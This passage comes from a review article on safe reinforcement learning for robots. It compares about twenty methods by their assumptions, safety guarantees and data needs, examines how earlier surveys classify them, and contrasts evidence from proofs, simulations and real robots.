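| Reachability filter | Known | Measured | Model, bound on disturbance | Safe state | No violation within the bound, during training | Trained (drone) | Data from the drone's own flights |
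| SafeOpt | Measured | Measured | Not needed | Safe controller setting | Every trial safe with high probability | Trained (drone) | 30 trials, 2.5 minutes |
| SafeMDP | Measured | None | Known | Safe states | Never unsafe with high probability, while exploring | None | 525 iterations |
| SABRE | Inferred | Measured | Unknown | Policy that is safe in every state | No unsafe action, during training | None | 7,000 episodes of five steps, plus labels |
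| LoBiSaRL | Inferred | Measured | Unknown, limit on movement | Cautious policy | Rest of the episode safe with a chosen probability, during training | None | Labels on small simulated grids |
| Lagrangian methods in Safety Gym | Measured | Measured | Unknown | None | None during training | None | 10 to 100 million steps |
| CPO | Measured | Measured | Unknown | Safe first policy, for the theorem | Limit on expected excess cost at each update, before approximations | None | 10 to 100 million steps in Safety Gym |
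| Safety layer | Measured | Measured | Learned, one step ahead | None | None | None | 1,000 random episodes before training |
| CRABS | Known | Measured | Learned | Safe policy | None | None | Up to 100,000 steps for the first policy alone |
| CoCoRL | Inferred | Known | Simulator | Safe demonstrations | Expected costs within limits, final policy only | None | About 200 demonstrations |
| DROPJ | Inferred | Inferred | Learned | Earlier recordings | None | None | 600,000 recorded steps, 500 answers |
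| Tilt limit on the Minitaur | Measured | Measured | Unknown | None | None | Trained (legged robot) | 120,000 steps, 1.5 hours |
| Recovery RL | Measured | Measured | Unknown | Recovery policy from staged violations | None | Trained (surgical arm) | 1,000 to 20,000 earlier steps in simulated tests |
| SEVI | Inferred | Not reported | Unknown | Recovery policy from demonstrations | None | Trained (arm) | 3 hours per run, 250 demonstrations |
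| SOOPER | Known | Measured | Learned | Cautious policy | Expected cost within budget in every episode, with high probability | Trained (race car) | 25,000 recorded steps in one experiment, then learning on the car |
| SBSRL | Known | Measured | Learned | Recordings of a safe policy | Budget holds throughout learning, for Gaussian process models | Trained (race car) | 25,000 recorded steps, then 75 episodes |
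| Eleven constraints for legged robots | Known in simulation | Measured | Simulator | None | None on the robot | Transferred | 1.6 billion simulated steps |
| SPiDR | Known in simulation | Measured | Several simulators | None | Expected cost within budget on the robot, if the penalty is large enough | Transferred | Millions of simulated steps |
| SafeDojo | Measured | Measured | Learned | Demonstrations | None | Transferred (arms) | 1,500 simulated runs per four tasks, 50 demonstrations per task |

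### Training-time guarantees and safe starts

Ten of the 21 methods have a proof that covers training. All ten require a safe start, but only five require a known safety function.

The other five methods don't need the formula, but they make other assumptions. SafeOpt and SafeMDP measure $g$ and need a limit on how irregular it can be. SafeMDP also needs exact dynamics. SABRE and LoBiSaRL infer safety from labels. SABRE requires the designer to list candidate functions that include the true one, while LoBiSaRL requires the designer to list features that predict safety. CPO needs only a cost signal, but the bound in its theorem is very loose.

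A safe start alone does not give a method a guarantee. CRABS begins with a safe policy, and SEVI has a recovery policy that people demonstrated, but neither has a proof. The closest thing to an exception is the agent of Plaut and colleagues, which is not in the table. It has no safe policy of its own, but it can ask a mentor, who in effect supplies a safe start one decision at a time.

SPiDR has a guarantee without a safe start because it makes its mistakes in a simulator, but its theorem covers only the finished policy.

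### Strong guarantees and hard tasks

No method in the table combines a guarantee against every violation with a difficult task. The shield and SABRE have the strictest guarantees, but their tests used a water tank, small grids, a simulated car and episodes of five steps. SEVI's arm receives two colour images of 128 by 128 pixels (98,304 numbers) and 19 other measurements, but SEVI has no guarantee. The methods for legged robots on stairs and for arms that follow written instructions have no guarantee either.

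The reachability filter comes closest to combining a safety guarantee with learning on a real robot. It protected a physical drone while it learned, and its guarantee covers every disturbance within the filter's bound. But the drone only had to follow a vertical path, and the safety model treated it as a point mass. The race cars had a harder task, with seven state variables, but the theorems behind their method limit only expected cost and do not strictly apply to the neural networks the cars used.

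A hard task can have a simple safety function, which can avoid this problem. ATACOM keeps an air hockey mallet inside the table's borders whatever action the policy outputs, so nobody has to prove anything about the policy. This works because the designer can specify the borders and the arm's geometry. But in the USB task, a safe contact force depends on how the connector meets the slot, and nobody supplied a model of that contact.

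### What the surveys counted

García and Fernández divided safe reinforcement learning methods into two groups. The first changes what the agent optimises, for example by considering the worst case or penalising variation in reward. The second keeps the objective and changes how the agent explores. Their overview has 16 entries in each group. Fourteen of those on exploration use outside knowledge, such as demonstrations or a teacher's advice, so the need for a safe start was already visible in 2015. Their selection may explain part of this pattern, because for the second group they concentrated on methods tested in risky domains.

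Only three of the 32 entries used constraints. By 2024, there were enough constrained methods for Wachi and colleagues to write a survey of only those methods. They list 47 algorithms, 41 of which learn by interacting with an environment. For these 41, the type of constraint largely predicts whether the survey lists a safety guarantee during training.

| What the constraint limits | Algorithms | Credited with a guarantee during training |
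|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | 18 | 1 |
| Expected visits to unsafe states | 4 | 1 |
| Probability of any unsafe state in a run | 4 | 4 |
| Expected cost at each step | 3 | 2 |
| Total cost, in every run | 2 | 0 |
| Cost at each step, in every run | 10 | 9 |

The remaining six algorithms learn from fixed datasets. Wachi and colleagues call their list a curated selection and do not explain how they chose it, so these numbers can't be used to estimate proportions across the whole field.

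Thirteen of the 41 algorithms on their list are available in well-maintained software libraries, but none of the 13 guarantees safety during training. An engineer who downloads one of them and runs it on a robot therefore gets, at best, a safety guarantee for the finished policy.

Brunke and colleagues recorded whether researchers tested their methods on abstract numerical examples, robot simulations or real robots. Papers on learning uncertain dynamics mostly used numerical examples, and papers on encouraging safety in reinforcement learning mostly used simulations. Papers on certifying learned controllers also used simulations most often, but had the largest share of real experiments. This is consistent with one point in the table, that a filter with a model can protect a robot from its first step. The 2021 review covers recent work that Brunke and colleagues considered significant for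 robotics, and it predates the race car experiments.

The more recent count by Stenger and colleagues, in which 16 of 110 hardware studies used safe exploration, covers only controller tuning. For neural networks, As, Tirumala and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots*, report more than 100 training runs with standard off-policy algorithms on three types of robot. They found that some common default settings can be harmful, while other choices gave stable learning across tasks. There is much less evidence for safe methods, with three physical runs each for SBSRL and SEVI, and five in each of two experiments for SOOPER.

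### Two survey entries that differ from the original papers

In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) prove that the safety layer's formula finds the nearest action that satisfies a linear model of the constraints. They assume that such an action exists and that at most one constraint matters at a time. A neural network learns the model from data, and the robot's safety after the action depends on how accurate that model is. The paper doesn't prove a theoretical guarantee during and after training, although Wachi and colleagues credit the safety layer with one.

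A small error in what the network has learned is enough to cause a violation. In the earlier example, the wheeled robot was 6 cm outside its safety margin, and each metre per second of speed brought it 5 cm closer per step. If the network has learned 4.5 cm instead, the layer allows a speed of 1.33 m/s, and the robot ends the step 7 mm inside the margin. Dalal and colleagues leave some slack for such errors but do not prove how much is enough.

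Dalal and colleagues report that their agents never violated a constraint during training in simulation. However, they counted violations only after the network had learned from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, each of which ended when the agent broke a constraint or ran out of time. They argue that this resembles an industrial plant that already has logs and a conservative backup controller. The comparison is fair for a data centre's cooling system, but a new robot has no such logs.

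Brunke and colleagues class the safety layer as a method that encourages safety without strict guarantees. When they tested it on a simulated cart with a pole, it had substantially fewer violations than standard PPO but needed careful tuning. Their summary table still lists it as satisfying constraints during learning, because that column records what a method enforces rather than what its authors have proved. Wachi and colleagues may have applied a similar standard, since they also list SafeMDP and the barrier-function filter under constraints that must hold with probability 1, although the original theorems guarantee safety only with high probability.

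The two surveys also disagree about CPO. Brunke and colleagues say that each update guarantees a policy that nearly satisfies the constraints, while Wachi and colleagues list no safety guarantee for it, during or after training. The original paper supports both descriptions, because it proves a limit on the excess cost but then replaces the exact update with an approximation. CPO therefore has a guarantee for an idealised algorithm, which the safety layer lacks, but neither method has one for the algorithm that researchers actually run.

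### Where proofs, simulations and robots agree and clash

All three kinds of evidence support making a method more cautious where it has little data. The proofs for Gaussian processes require an error band, and two comparisons on physical machines support the same idea for neural networks. On a race car, SBSRL used uncertainty about the car's motion and had lower safety costs than a version that used only the average prediction of its networks. On a robot arm, SEVI used uncertainty about the risk and had 53% fewer unsafe events than a version that ignored uncertainty. In SEVI's two simulated tasks, the reduction was 34% and 14%. Because the two methods used different kinds of uncertainty, the benefit does not seem to depend on one technique.

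They also agree that a model saves data. Brunke and colleagues gave a simulated quadrotor's controller a model that overstated the quadrotor's mass by 50%. After correcting the model with 800 data points, or 80 seconds of flight, the controller kept the quadrotor within its limits. The reinforcement learning agents in the cart test had no model, and each used more than nine hours of simulated time, about 400 times as much. This ratio is only a rough indication because the two tests involved different machines.

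Proofs and robot experiments differ on how much caution is necessary. SafeOpt's original proof requires far more data than the 30 trials the drone seems to have needed with a narrower error band. A proof can also leave out the relevant danger. Before the drone's serious crash, its safety function did not account for sensor noise, and no choice of error band would have corrected that.

Real robots have needed less data than simulations suggested, but they have also been less safe. The step counts in Safety Gym suggested that a robot would need days or weeks of motion, yet the Minitaur learned to walk on a flat floor in an hour and a half. Simulations did not predict the high safety costs that ordinary domain randomisation led to on real robots, or the UR5 arm's extra speed violations. Raibo did stay within its joint limits outdoors, but those limits are easier to simulate.
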